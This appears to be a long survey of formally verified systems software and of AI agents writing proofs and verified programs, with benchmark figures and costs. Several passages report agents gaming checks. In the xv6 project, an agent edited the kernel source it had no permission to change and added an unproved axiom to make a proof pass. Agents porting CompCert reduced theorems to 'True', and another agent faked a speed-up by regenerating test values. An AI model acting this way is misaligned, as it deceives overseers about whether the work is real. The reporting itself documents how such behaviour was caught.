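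SeKVM (2021) is a version of KVM, Linux's hypervisor, with a small verified core. A hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one computer, and in ordinary KVM a flaw anywhere in Linux could let one customer read another's data. Researchers at Columbia University moved the control of memory into the core and proved that it protects each virtual machine's data even if the rest of Linux is malicious. SeKVM kept KVM's features and multicore speed, and most applications ran within 10% of their speed on unmodified KVM. The slowdown comes mainly from extra switches between Linux and the core. The proof took 6.9 lines per line of code. It guarantees only the secrecy and integrity of the virtual machines' data, so a Linux bug could still stop the machines from running.

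Amazon put a similar design into production in June 2026. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small Rust component that the rest of Amazon's hypervisor must go through to reach a customer's memory. The proofs cover the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and Amazon plans to extend them. The Mainstream's *AWS launches Graviton5 with 192 cores and formally verified VM isolation technology* reports that the proofs run to more than 330,000 lines and that the existing hypervisor still handles scheduling and other management.

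Amazon has not published the engine's overhead. InfoQ (2026) reports that the ClickHouse database ran 36% faster on the new machines than on the previous generation. But the new machines also have a new processor, so the figure shows only that any slowdown from the engine was smaller than the gain from the processor.

### Rust's ownership rules in Atmosphere

In Verus, Rust's type checker does most of the work of ruling out stray pointers, which the seL4 team had to do by hand. A program may follow a raw pointer only if it holds a matching permission, a piece of ghost code that also records what the memory contains. Rust's ownership rules prevent the program from copying the permission, and the program must give it up when it frees the memory. Two parts of a program therefore cannot both change the same object unnoticed. In *Verus*, Lattuada and colleagues (2023) verified a doubly linked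 list this way. The list took 151 lines of code and 234 lines of specification and proof, which the tool checks in about five seconds.

The compiler removes the permissions, so the compiled program uses the same pointers a C programmer would use. This removed a source of slowness in earlier automated projects. Hyperkernel (2017), for example, needed an interface so simple that a program opening a file had to choose the file's number itself. Atmosphere, a microkernel from the University of Utah, has linked lists like Linux's, and removing an item takes the same time however long the list is.

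Chen and colleagues reduced the proof further by keeping all of Atmosphere's permissions in one flat table. In the more obvious arrangement, each level of a tree holds the permissions for the level below, so a proof about the whole tree has to descend level by level. A page table, which translates a program's memory addresses into physical ones, is a tree with four levels. The proof that adding one translation leaves the others unchanged took about 30 lines for Atmosphere's page table, compared with about 200 for the page table of NrOS, another Verus project.

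The Atmosphere kernel has 6,048 lines of verified code, with 3.3 lines of specification and proof for each line of code. The verified part took about one and a half person-years, compared with 11 for seL4's proof, and a recent laptop can check everything in under 20 seconds. AI may reduce the labour further. In *VeruSAGE*, Yang, Neamtu and colleagues (2025) found that AI agents could write the proofs for 83% of 157 functions taken from Atmosphere.

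A message and its reply take 1,058 cycles on Atmosphere, 3% more than the 1,026 on seL4. The seL4 figure is close to the 986 cycles that Mi and colleagues measured on a similar Intel processor, so the Atmosphere team seems to have run seL4 properly. *Secure OS* (Heiser, 2025) attributes 790 of those 986 cycles to hardware operations that no kernel can avoid. If those operations also took 790 cycles in the Atmosphere comparison, Atmosphere's own code took 268 cycles, about 14% more than seL4's 236.

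Atmosphere also relies on about 3,000 lines of unverified Rust and 172 lines of unverified assembly, including the code that enters and leaves the kernel. It has returned to a single lock, which avoids the hardest part of CertiKOS's proof. This must explain some of the drop from 14.9 lines of proof per line of code in CertiKOS to 3.3 in Atmosphere, though the comparison of page tables suggests that better tools and organisation also matter a great deal.

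### Baselines and missing features

| System | Year | Baseline | Run-time gap | Lines of proof per line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSCQ | 2015 | ext4, same guarantee | 84% (email) | about 10, compared with xv6's C code |
| Cogent file systems | 2016 | C file systems | about 100% in processor time | 15 (two functions) |
| DFSCQ | 2017 | ext4 | near 0% on slow disks, larger on fast ones | — |
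| DaisyNFS | 2022 | Linux file server with ext4, same guarantee | about 11% on many tests, 67% on small files | 8 |
| IronFleet replication | 2015 | unverified Go service | up to 140% | about 8 |
| Amazon's authorisation engine | 2024 | Amazon's old Java engine | about −67% | 5 |
| CertiKOS | 2016 | — | — | 14.9 |
| SeKVM | 2021 | unmodified KVM | under 10% for most applications | 6.9 |
| Atmosphere | 2025 | seL4 | 3% (message and reply) | 3.3 |

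The performance gaps are mostly smaller in the later systems, but the baselines differ too much to calculate a rate of improvement. The file-system teams ran ext4 with slower settings that matched their own systems' guarantees. That is the right way to measure the slowdown from verification, but most people don't run ext4 that way. With its usual settings, ext4 wrote large files about 60% faster in the DaisyNFS tests. Atmosphere's baseline for messages was fast but also verified. Amazon's baseline was an old program that its engineers had been afraid to optimise, and an unverified rewrite might have gained just as much speed.

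Several of the verified systems also did less than the systems they were compared with. DaisyNFS has no symbolic or hard links, and it cannot delay writing data to disk until a client asks, which reduces its speed. Atmosphere's web server handled 99,400 requests a second, compared with 70,900 for Nginx on Linux, but it serves only fixed pages and runs in the same program as the network driver. In a test of Google's method for spreading traffic over many servers, Linux with a specialised fast driver processed 9.7 million packets a second. Atmosphere processed 13.3 million with a second core running its driver, but on one core it processed 8.8 million, about 9% fewer than Linux.

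SeKVM and Amazon's authorisation engine are the clearest exceptions, since each does the same job as the system it replaced. SeKVM's developers achieved this by leaving most of KVM unverified, and Amazon's developers did so by spending four years on fewer than 3,000 lines of code.

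## Proofs written by AI for existing software, 2025 and 2026

Few organisations can spend four years on fewer than 3,000 lines of code, as Amazon did, so most software in use has no proof. AI coding agents may change that. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer described trying Anthropic's agent Claude Code on interactive theorem proving when the agent was new. It could complete many complex proof steps alone, but it still needed a person as "project manager". In *Prediction*, from December 2025, Kleppmann expected AI to make verification cheap enough for far more software. He argued that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again.

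### The xv6 kernel

xv6 is a small Unix-like kernel written for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe how they verified it with Claude Code in 102 days. Both had helped to build the verified file systems FSCQ, DFSCQ and DaisyNFS, and Kaashoek is one of xv6's authors.

The xv6 kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 machine instructions. It runs on several cores with many small locks, accepts interrupts while kernel code is running, and includes a file system that must survive power cuts. Earlier verified kernels lacked at least one of these features. xv6 was not designed to be verified, and when the code was hard to verify, Kaashoek and Zeldovich generally had the agents find a harder proof instead of changing the code.

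Their main theorem limits what can appear on the console. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or an error message from a list, such as one saying that memory has run out. The theorem also covers several other commands, which users can combine, and files that must still be there after a restart. To prove it, the agents had to show that the kernel starts all the cores, finds the right program on the disk, loads it, and switches between programs without corrupting any of them. If the user goes beyond these commands, for example by overwriting the program that reads commands, the theorem guarantees only that the kernel stays intact.

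For the processor, the proof uses the official formal model of RISC-V, which breaks each instruction into smaller steps. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added their own models of shared memory, the disk, the serial ports, the interrupt controller and power failures. In the combined model, eight cores and all the devices run at once, and their steps can interleave in any order.

### Ownership instead of interleavings

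Suppose several cores each add 1 to a shared counter protected by a lock. A direct proof would have to consider every order in which the cores could reach the lock.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich avoided this by using concurrent separation logic, in which code may access memory only if it owns that memory. While the lock is free, it owns the counter. A core gains ownership of the counter when it takes the lock and must return ownership when it releases the lock. Nothing else can own the counter until then, so the agents could prove the addition correct as if there were only one core. A general theorem then combines such separate proofs into a statement about every possible interleaving.

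The same rules apply to devices. When the kernel asks the disk to copy data into memory, it gives the disk ownership of that memory until the disk has finished. The ownership rules exposed a bug in the code that sends characters to the console. User programs and the kernel's own error messages reached the serial port by separate routes, and each route was correct if it alone owned the port. The conflict appeared when the agents tried to combine the two proofs, because the port would have needed two owners. On a real machine, the two routes together could have overfilled the port's buffer.

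### Verifying what GCC emits

The theorem is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so the C compiler, assembler and linker are not in the trusted computing base. The kernel can be compiled with any GCC optimisation, provided the agents can prove the resulting code correct.

One such optimisation surprised Kaashoek and Zeldovich. xv6 keeps its processes in an array of 360-byte entries. To find an entry's position, the kernel subtracts the array's address from the entry's address and divides by 360. GCC avoids the division instruction by using the fact that 360 = 8 × 45. It divides by 8 by shifting the number three bits to the right. It then divides by 45 by multiplying by a 64-bit constant whose product with 45 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2⁶⁴. The processor discards everything above 64 bits, so the multiplication cancels the 45.

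With 8-bit numbers the constant would be 165, since 45 × 165 = 7,425 = 29 × 256 + 1. The entry at position 3 is 1,080 bytes from the start of the array, and the shift turns 1,080 into 135. Multiplying 135 by 165 gives 22,275, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 256. The method works only for exact multiples of 45, so starting from 136 it would give 168. The agents proved that the trick gives the right position, whereas anyone who verifies only the C code has to trust GCC to apply it in the right places.

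Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the normal output of an ordinary compiler, so the proof does not slow the software. As with Intel's circuits, the verified system and the baseline are the same. By contrast, the machine-code check of seL4 worked fully only when GCC optimised less, which slowed the kernel.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich did change xv6's source to fix bugs, and some fixes add a little work. The kernel now clears stale instructions from the processor's cache each time it returns to a user program, and it waits for a lock before printing error messages. They also removed a keyboard shortcut that listed the running processes, because it read data without taking the proper locks. They don't report timings, but these changes should make little difference to speed. However, xv6 is not a fast kernel. Its file system was much slower than Linux's ext4 in the FSCQ tests, and verifying xv6's machine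 code doesn't make it faster.

### 240 lines of proof for each line of code

| Part of the xv6 development | Lines of Rocq | Lines per line of kernel code |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including files generated by tools | 1,597,440 | 240 |
| Written by agents | 1,266,274 | 190 |
| Written by agents about the kernel itself | 724,667 | 109 |

The proof of seL4's C code took about 19 lines of proof per line of code. Of the three xv6 figures, 109 is probably the fairest to compare with this, because the larger ones include general theory about the processor and proofs about user programs. Even by that figure, the xv6 proof is almost six times as long relative to the code it covers.

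Part of the difference comes from covering machine code and many cores, and part comes from the way agents work. Human proof engineers rely on general search commands that fill in many small steps. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had the agents replace many of these commands with long, specific arguments, which the computer checks faster. An agent later translated the whole development into Lean, and the result was about half as long and took a fifth of the time to check. Lines of proof per line of code was already a rough measure of labour when people wrote the proofs, and it is even rougher when agents write them.

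Checking the Rocq version takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, while a laptop can check all of Atmosphere, a kernel of similar size, in under 20 seconds. The agents had to run such checks constantly, so slow checking slowed the writing of the proof.

### The people in charge of the agents

Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, half of them no longer than 13 words. The prompts total about 160,000 words, roughly three times the length of their paper. In many, they just told an agent to finish a particular proof. In the long ones, they mostly told it which abstraction to use or rejected one it had proposed.

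Without guidance, the agents specified every file-system function in terms of the individual bytes on the disk. These specifications were so long and fragile that the agents couldn't finish the proofs. The agents succeeded after Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them introduce files, directories and a directory tree as separate concepts. The agents were also poor at deciding which code should own which memory, but good at completing a proof once somebody had decided this.

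Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas and special cases without getting closer to its goal. The remedy was to stop it, discard its work and start again with a more precise goal. In three cases this took three attempts. Agents could do some of this correction for each other. One spent about two days revising a faulty design for the part of the kernel that keeps disk blocks in memory. Two other agents then put the design through about ten rounds of criticism in a few hours, and the first agent finished the proof in about two more hours.

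One bug in xv6 shows where Kleppmann's argument about the proof checker is too optimistic. When a process deleted a file, xv6 marked the file's on-disk record as free before dropping its own reference to that record. Before the first process finished, a second process could reuse the record for a new file and delete that file too. The record would then belong to no file but stay marked as in use until the next restart.

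Because of this bug, an agent could not prove that xv6 gives each new file an unused record. On one attempt it changed the kernel's source code to make the proof work, and on another it added an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. The checker alone would have accepted both, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed the code change because the agent had no permission to alter the official copy of xv6, and the axiom because an automatic report lists every axiom behind the main theorem. They hesitated over the eventual fix, which handled file records in an unfamiliar way, but adopted it in the standard version of xv6 after the agents proved the repaired kernel correct.

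The project exposed 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in the search program grep. Some could crash the kernel. Another arose because the kernel relied on a default setting in the emulator that people had always used to test it. The official RISC-V specification gives the opposite default, so the kernel would have failed on hardware that followed the specification. The agents' work also exposed a bug in the formal model of RISC-V and another in the tool that translates this model into Lean.

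### What the xv6 theorem leaves out

The theorem limits what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a kernel that froze at startup would satisfy it. Proofs that something eventually happens are called liveness proofs, and xv6 has none. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system and confirmed that it produces output.

The theorem also doesn't show that one program can't learn another's secrets. This may be a large omission, since the corresponding proof for seL4 took more than 40 person-months even after the team had proved the kernel correct. xv6's kernel isn't designed to hide such information, so a proof might require changes that slow the kernel down.

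Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof also relies on a model of the machine, which assumes that a core's writes to memory become visible to other cores in order. RISC-V permits chips with weaker guarantees, and the theorem does not apply to them. To test the model, they ran 77 short programs on an emulator and, where possible, on a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor. They found 35 discrepancies. Most did not affect the proof, but the model of the disk handled requests strictly in order, while the emulated disk sometimes reordered them. The theorem therefore did not cover the emulated disk until they corrected the model and revised the driver's proof.

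### Repairing the proof after a recompile

A proof about machine code is easy to break. If a programmer adds one line of C, GCC may choose different instructions and move much of the kernel to new addresses, and every proof that mentions an address that changed will fail. Human proof engineers would be unlikely to agree to repair thousands of lines of proof after each recompile.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved the proof to a new version of xv6 26 times, and could measure the repair in 25 cases. The median repair took an agent 35 minutes and needed two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours, because a new check in the source had changed a specification as well as most of the addresses. Together, the 25 repairs took 39.5 hours, or 1.8% of the agents' working time. For seL4, one change to less than 5% of the code took about a person-year to verify. That change altered assumptions throughout the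 kernel, so it was harder than most of xv6's, but the difference is still large. If repairs are as quick for larger systems, developers will be able to keep improving their code without giving up the proof.

### What the proof cost

Kaashoek and Zeldovich spent less than $3,000 on Claude subscriptions, or about 45 cents per line of kernel code. They also rented several computers but don't say how much the rental cost.

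A subscription is a flat fee, so the true price of this much computing may be higher. The agents produced 235 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, and read 174 billion. All but 2.5 billion of the tokens they read were text that the system had processed before and kept in a cache, which providers usually charge for at a lower rate. Suppose a customer paid by the token, at $25 per million written, $5 per million newly read and 50 cents per million reread from the cache. The bill would be:

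235.3 × $25 + 2,500 × $5 + 171,800 × $0.50 ≈ $104,000

At these assumed prices, the work would cost about 35 times as much as the subscriptions. More than four-fifths of the bill would be for rereading cached text, so an estimate based on the length of the finished proof would be far too low. The true token count is somewhat higher than recorded, since about 9% of the records are missing.

The researchers' own time was probably worth more than either sum. If both worked full time for all 102 days, they spent 0.56 person-years. At $500,000 per person-year, a high estimate, that comes to $280,000. Adding the $104,000 gives about $58 per line, compared with $362 to $400 for seL4. The seL4 figure includes designing and writing the kernel, whereas xv6 already existed.

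The gap is larger if only labour is counted. seL4's proof took about 20 person-years, including work on tools, so xv6's took less than a thirtieth as much. Some of the difference comes from progress unrelated to AI. The seL4 team had to build much of their own theory, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich started from an established separation logic and an official processor model. They were also unusually well qualified, so a team without their experience would probably need more time and might not recognise a bad abstraction. Nobody has yet repeated the work with ordinary kernel programmers in charge.

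Computing costs may fall, because not every step needs the best model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Fable, Anthropic's most capable model, to plan large changes, but found the smaller Opus and Sonnet adequate for individual proofs given a clear specification.

### 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem verified far more code than the xv6 project's small kernel, but proved much less about it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Zeldovich worked on both projects, so they are not independent evidence.

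The libraries are all part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzz test is a small program that passes machine-generated data to a library, often millions of times, and checks for crashes. The team turned these tests into specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 such tests. They address whether the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes.

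Starting from fuzz tests avoided writing specifications from scratch. A fuzz test already contains a realistic way to call the library, and hardly anyone would dispute that a library shouldn't crash.

The property is far weaker than functional correctness, though, since a library that always returned the wrong answer could satisfy it. The proofs also don't cover functions that the tests never call, or applications that call the library differently than the tests do.

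The Russian news site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of Rocq. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. The kernel part of the xv6 proof has 83 lines per instruction, presumably because its theorem is stronger and it has to deal with many cores.

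OpenNET reports that Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. In a separate, harder task, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

As with xv6, the team verified compiled code, so any effect on speed comes only from the fixes. They compiled the libraries for RISC-V and proved them correct in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most desktop computers and servers have x86 or Arm processors, which need the source compiled again, and the proofs don't cover the resulting code. People who use those machines still benefit from the fixes.

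In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presents a machine-checked proof covering an entire Linux process that runs a 64-bit x86 program, including the standard C library built into it. The security companies Zellic and V12 believe it is the first of its kind. They too combined AI models with expert guidance. Leip says that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V, but that verifying machine code lets them handle many languages and compilers, as well as hand-optimised assembly. If the method scales, it would remove the main reason to accept slower code from a verified compiler.

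### Specifications that promise too little

Once agents can write proofs with little human effort, more of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the xv6 project supports their claim, since most of its human effort went into those tasks.

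Language models can also write specifications, with mixed results. VeriFast, a tool for verifying programs that use pointers, needs the programmer to supply preconditions, postconditions and many further hints. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found that 92% of the preconditions and postconditions written by language models preserved the intended behaviour, but only 31.4% of the functions passed verification. Wrong conditions are a worse problem than failed verifications, because the tool reports the failures, whereas a program can satisfy a wrong condition and pass. If 8% of the specifications in a 200-function project were wrong, a reviewer would have about 16 to find.

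Most verification tools compare a program with its specification, as *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out, and have only a limited ability to tell whether the specification captures what people wanted. Even experts overlook subtle errors in specifications. Researchers have started to build tests for such errors, and *VerusEval* (2026) judges specifications written by language models for Verus on more than whether the verifier accepts them.

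An extreme case is a vacuous specification, which a system satisfies for a trivial reason. *LASA* (2025), which uses language models to write security properties for chips, gives the example of a rule that every request is eventually followed by a grant. A system in which nobody makes a request satisfies this rule even if it never issues a grant.

Software can detect this kind of vacuity by checking the system with "a grant follows" replaced by something always true, then again with it replaced by something always false. With the false version, the rule in effect means that no request ever occurs. If the system passes both times, the part about grants made no difference, so the original success was vacuous. Testing every part of a rule this way takes at most about n times as long as checking the rule once, where n is the rule's length.

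Some useless theorems are harder to catch than the ones that agents reduced to "True" while porting CompCert to Lean. Near the end of the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to confirm that all the work was complete. It replied that the proof of safety after a power cut was unfinished. The theorem assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it did not cover files that a user had saved before the power failed. An agent had recorded the problem in a design document, but it was one item in a long list, and neither researcher had read that far.

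Kaashoek and Zeldovich's main defence is a single theorem at the top. If an agent gives one function too weak a specification, or a precondition that no caller can meet, the proof of the top theorem will normally fail, because some other part of the kernel needs the missing guarantee. People therefore can check the thousands of intermediate statements less carefully, but they still have to check the top theorem and everything it refers to.

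The definitions behind the console theorem, which a reviewer must still read, run to 4,627 lines, about 70% of the length of the kernel they describe. Of these, 1,591 lines describe what the system may print, and most of the rest describe memory and devices. The official processor model adds another 21,212 lines. This is far less to read than the 1.6 million lines of the whole development, but not obviously less than xv6's source code. However, if the definitions are right, a mistake in the source can no longer go unnoticed. Several teams can also share the processor model, as they did long before this project.

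### Finding bugs without a complete specification

People who doubt the strongest claims for AI-written proofs often still recommend the method. Boris Cherny, who leads the development of Claude Code, reported that an AI model had formalised one of Anthropic's software packages, mostly in Lean, and produced 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus think that the bugs were real and the method is very good at finding them, but that such a run doesn't establish whether the program is correct. They disagree both with readers who concluded that anyone could now verify a program with a prompt and with those who dismissed the exercise as play-acting. They add that a formal model is useful even before anyone completes a proof, because engineers can test later versions of the program against it.

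In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is also very optimistic about verification, but he doesn't have much confidence in a system just because it is called "formally verified". He argues that people use the phrase for many different things and that verified systems can still have bugs.

The xv6 project shows how an incomplete proof can help. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found one bug while specifying the system call that stops a process. When the call was given the number 0, which belongs to no process, the kernel marked an unused slot in its table, and the next process to occupy that slot died as soon as it started. This broke none of the kernel's internal rules, so the earlier proofs had not exposed it, but it made the call awkward to describe. The UCLA team had found security errors in the same way in the 1970s. Bugs found along the way are worth fixing even if the resulting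 theorem is weak or vacuous, and such a theorem does harm only when somebody relies on it.

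## Programs written together with their proofs, 2025 and 2026

The xv6 proof does not slow xv6 down, because the agents had to prove existing code correct. An agent that writes a new program together with its proof can choose the code, and simple code is easier to prove correct. The proof also gives the agent no reason to choose fast code, because a correctness specification, like CompCert's theorem, usually sets no limit on running time.

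### The polygon program

In June 2026 a programmer known as schildep on GitHub and permute on Hacker News published a program that computes the overlap of two polygons. The programmer's *Formally verified polygon intersection* reports that Anthropic's model Opus 4.8 wrote both the program and its Lean proof in one attempt, while earlier models needed a person to supply the proof strategy in steps. According to The Context's *Opus 4.8 One-Shots an Algorithm With Its Proof*, the model worked alone for about eight hours, and a reviewer has to read only 87 lines of specification.

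The Context also reported, from schildep's notes, that an agent forced to verify its work tends to write slower code or to ignore practical needs that the specification leaves out. schildep guessed that this happens because the difficulty of the proof pushes agents towards simpler code, and because their training data contains hardly any practical verified software. This was one person's impression of one project, and measuring the program's speed was still a planned next step.

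In July schildep published a three-dimensional version, with 93 lines of specification, more than 1,000 lines of code and over 60,000 lines of proof. In *Formally verified 3D CSG*, permute expected it to be slower than an established unverified library, mainly because of its exact arithmetic. The program stores every coordinate as a fraction whose numerator and denominator are whole numbers of unlimited size. These numbers get longer as the program combines fractions (1/7 + 1/11 = 18/77), so it soon has to multiply very long numbers.

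Fast geometry programs mostly avoid this work. To find out which side of a plane a point is on, a program calculates a number and checks its sign. If ordinary floating-point arithmetic gives 3.2 with a rounding error of at most 0.001, the true value must be positive. The program needs exact arithmetic only when the result is within the rounding error of zero. permute thought that a program of this kind could meet the same specification and run much faster, but reviewers would have to trust additional assumptions about floating-point numbers. The agent's program is therefore slow largely because of a choice that keeps the proof simple, which fits schildep's first guess.

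A data structure that makes proofs easier can also make a program slower. *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (Fang and Xiong, 2026) describes an interpreter for 47 RISC-V instructions that an agent wrote and proved in 30 minutes. The interpreter represents simulated memory as a list of address-value pairs. Proofs about lists are easy to write, but reading a byte can require searching the list, whereas an ordinary emulator indexes directly into an array.

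### Djinnlang's three test programs

In *Djinnlang*, Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026) tested how much a program's speed can vary when its specification is fixed. In their language, also called Djinnlang, a person writes only the specification. A translator turns it into proof tasks for Dafny, and a language model writes both the program and the proofs. For example, the specification for a function that finds the largest number in a list is that the result is in the list and no number in the list is larger.

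The model must also prove that the specification is unambiguous, meaning that it permits only one output for each input:

if o₁ and o₂ both satisfy the specification for input x, then o₁ = o₂

In the example, any two permitted results would both be in the list and neither could exceed the other, so they would have to be equal. The requirement therefore determines what the model's program must output, but sets no limit on how long it takes.

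Henniger and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra specifications for a Sudoku solver, a compressor, and an interpreter for a small programming language. The compressor was in the LZ77 style, which replaces repeated data with references to earlier copies, and it had to find the shortest possible encoding. Each model wrote a verified version of each program and then had one round to make it faster. Both models completed all the proofs. The table gives running times in seconds.

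| Task | Fable, first version | Fable, optimised | Astra, first version | Astra, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, hard puzzles | 0.65 | 0.13 | over 900 | 47.84 |
| Sudoku, 3,000 puzzles | 0.40 | 0.31 | over 900 | 4.31 |
| Compressor, 4 MB of text | 0.91 | 0.63 | crashed | 25.63 |
| Compressor, 2 MB of DNA data | 0.33 | 0.24 | crashed | 28.55 |
| Compressor, 1 MB of repeating data | 0.32 | 0.12 | crashed | 3.26 |
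| Interpreter, a billion steps | 76.9 | 18.5 | 211.7 | 189.3 |
| Interpreter, Ackermann function | 27.7 | 6.5 | 787.6 | 714.5 |
| Interpreter, prime numbers | 23.6 | 6.6 | over 900 | 61.7 |

Henniger and colleagues describe Astra's programs as "three to four hundred times slower", which must mean from 3 to 400 times, because the slowdown among the optimised versions ranges from 9 times for the prime numbers to 368 times for the hard puzzles.

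The faster programs needed more code and more proof, and they cost far more to produce. The next table covers the optimised versions and gives the cost of both rounds at list prices.

| Program | Fable: lines of code | Fable: lines of proof | Fable: cost | Astra: lines of code | Astra: lines of proof | Astra: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 448 | 1,274 | $87 | 197 | 468 | $10 |
| Compressor | 545 | 2,585 | $320 | 210 | 356 | $19 |
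| Interpreter | 1,440 | 2,564 | $619 | 359 | 514 | $10 |

Fable took 21 hours and cost $1,026 in total. Astra took 33 minutes and cost $47 by Henniger and colleagues' estimate, although the costs of its stages add up to only about $40.

Henniger and colleagues attribute much of the difference to ambition. Fable worked for hours on fast code, while Astra stopped soon after it had something that passed. They don't know whether Astra would have caught up given the same amount of time. The first compressors fit this explanation. Astra's had 72 lines of code and 206 of proof, while Fable's had 448 lines of code and 2,339 of proof. The specification defines the shortest encoding by a recurrence, a rule that refers back to itself for the rest of the data. A short program that follows such a rule directly is easy to prove correct but can call itself once for every few bytes, and Astra's compressor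 crashed when it ran out of space for nested calls. Dafny had accepted a proof that the compressor always finishes, but Dafny's logic puts no limit on that space.

Fable's optimisation round made the interpreter about four times as fast. It took 12 hours, cost $546 (more than half of Fable's total), and almost quadrupled the size of the proof. Fable also became five times as fast on the hard Sudoku puzzles, for $36. Astra's round made its two unusable programs usable, but sped up the interpreter by only about 10% on two of the three tasks in the table.

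All these programs come with proofs that they meet the same specifications, so the requirement for a proof can't explain why some are hundreds of times slower than others. The results don't measure the run-time gap between verified and unverified programs, because Henniger and colleagues didn't time any unverified ones. They do show that a correctness proof is little guide to a program's speed. A dishonest model could even make a program deliberately slow on certain inputs, and the proof would still pass. Henniger and colleagues plan to let programmers specify limits on running time.

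### How much of the slowness comes from Lean

Many of the new verified programs are written in Lean, which is both a proof assistant and a programming language. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a Zstandard decompressor written in Lean that ran 10 times slower than the ordinary zstd tool.

Language models proved several facts about the table the decompressor uses to decode data. Each entry gives a symbol, a number of bits to read and a base number, and adding the value of those bits to the base gives the position of the next entry. In a table of 16 entries, for example, an entry with two bits and a base of 12 leads to position 12, 13, 14 or 15. The models proved that the next position is always inside the table. A fast decoding loop can safely omit a check only if this kind of fact holds. The proofs took about 20 minutes and a small part of a $20 monthly subscription.

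The models had to rewrite the code that builds the table because it updated variables step by step, which is harder to reason about in Lean. The proof therefore required a change to the program, but that change probably accounts for little of the tenfold slowdown, since a decoder builds a table once and then uses it for many symbols. ImperialViolet mentions the slowdown as an example of the limits of a high-level language.

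Lean programs work mostly with values that cannot change. To avoid constant copying, a running program counts the references to each array and updates the array in place if there is only one. If a programmer accidentally keeps a second reference, the program copies the whole array at the next update, so a small change to the code can make the program far slower. Cogent's linear types prevent this mistake, but Lean has no such rule. On the Lean users' chat forum, Himmel pointed out that Rust and C++ programs need no reference counting and follow fewer pointers to reach their data (Butterley and Himmel, 2025).

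*Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger measurement. Agents translated C, C++, Go and Rust programs into Lean and tested the translations against the originals. Across 51 tasks in 17 applications, the Lean versions took about 7.6 times as long to run as the originals. The agents had not proved anything about these translations, so the slowdown must come from Lean and from the translation itself. A verified Lean program that runs several times slower than a C program is therefore weak evidence that proof makes agents write slow code.

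### Searching for a faster equivalent

The main purpose of the translations was to give agents something to optimise. Ye and colleagues let an agent rewrite a function f as a faster function g, provided that it also proved

f(x) = g(x) for every input x

The old program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a separate one, and the old program can be simple and slow. CryptOpt works similarly, but its search makes small changes to short routines without loops, while an agent can replace the whole algorithm.

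One of the test functions finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list. For the list 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, the answer is 3, because 3, 4, 5 is one of the longest. The original function goes through the list and at each number tries both taking it and skipping it. For 20 numbers in increasing order, this produces about a million combinations. The agent's version starts at the end of the list and records, for each number, the longest increasing subsequence that begins there. For 20 numbers, it needs about 200 comparisons. It ran almost 4,500 times as fast as the original on the test inputs.

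The proof was harder to find than the faster algorithm. The old function keeps track of the last number it took, and the new one looks up results in a table. The agent connected them with a lemma stating that the table gives the old function's answer for every remaining part of the list and every possible previous number. In general, an agent can't tell from a failed proof whether its new program is wrong or the proof is merely incomplete, so it may abandon a fast version for one that is easier to prove.

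Agents using the model GPT-5.6 Sol found faster versions, also proved correct, of 156 out of 189 small functions. Over all 189, the geometric mean speed-up was 1.85 times, but the median was only 1.12 times, and 38 functions became more than twice as fast. The largest speed-up, 128,292 times, came from using a formula instead of a loop to add up numbers. These functions were easy to speed up because their programmers had aimed for correctness and mostly used lists.

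In the 17 translated applications, the agents chose which functions to rewrite. They produced 92 proved replacements, with an average speed-up of 1.86 times. Many of these eliminated repeated work. For example, one function had removed duplicates by filtering the whole list after each insertion, and its replacement did it in a single pass. But the applications as a whole became only 1.12 times as fast on average, because the rest of their work took as long as before.

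Even after optimisation, the Lean applications took about 6.8 times as long as the C, C++, Go and Rust originals and were faster in only 3 of the 51 tasks. Across the 40 programs that the agents translated, the Lean versions passed only 88% of the tests that the originals passed.

Requiring exact equality rules out some useful optimisations, such as adding floating-point numbers in a different order, which can change the last digit of the result. Many users would accept that change, but weaker checks also let through false speed-ups. Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 39.5% of the graphics-processor programs an automatic optimiser had accepted, and an agent that seemed to make a system six times as fast but had regenerated the test values instead of storing them. An unverified program may look faster partly because it does less than it should.

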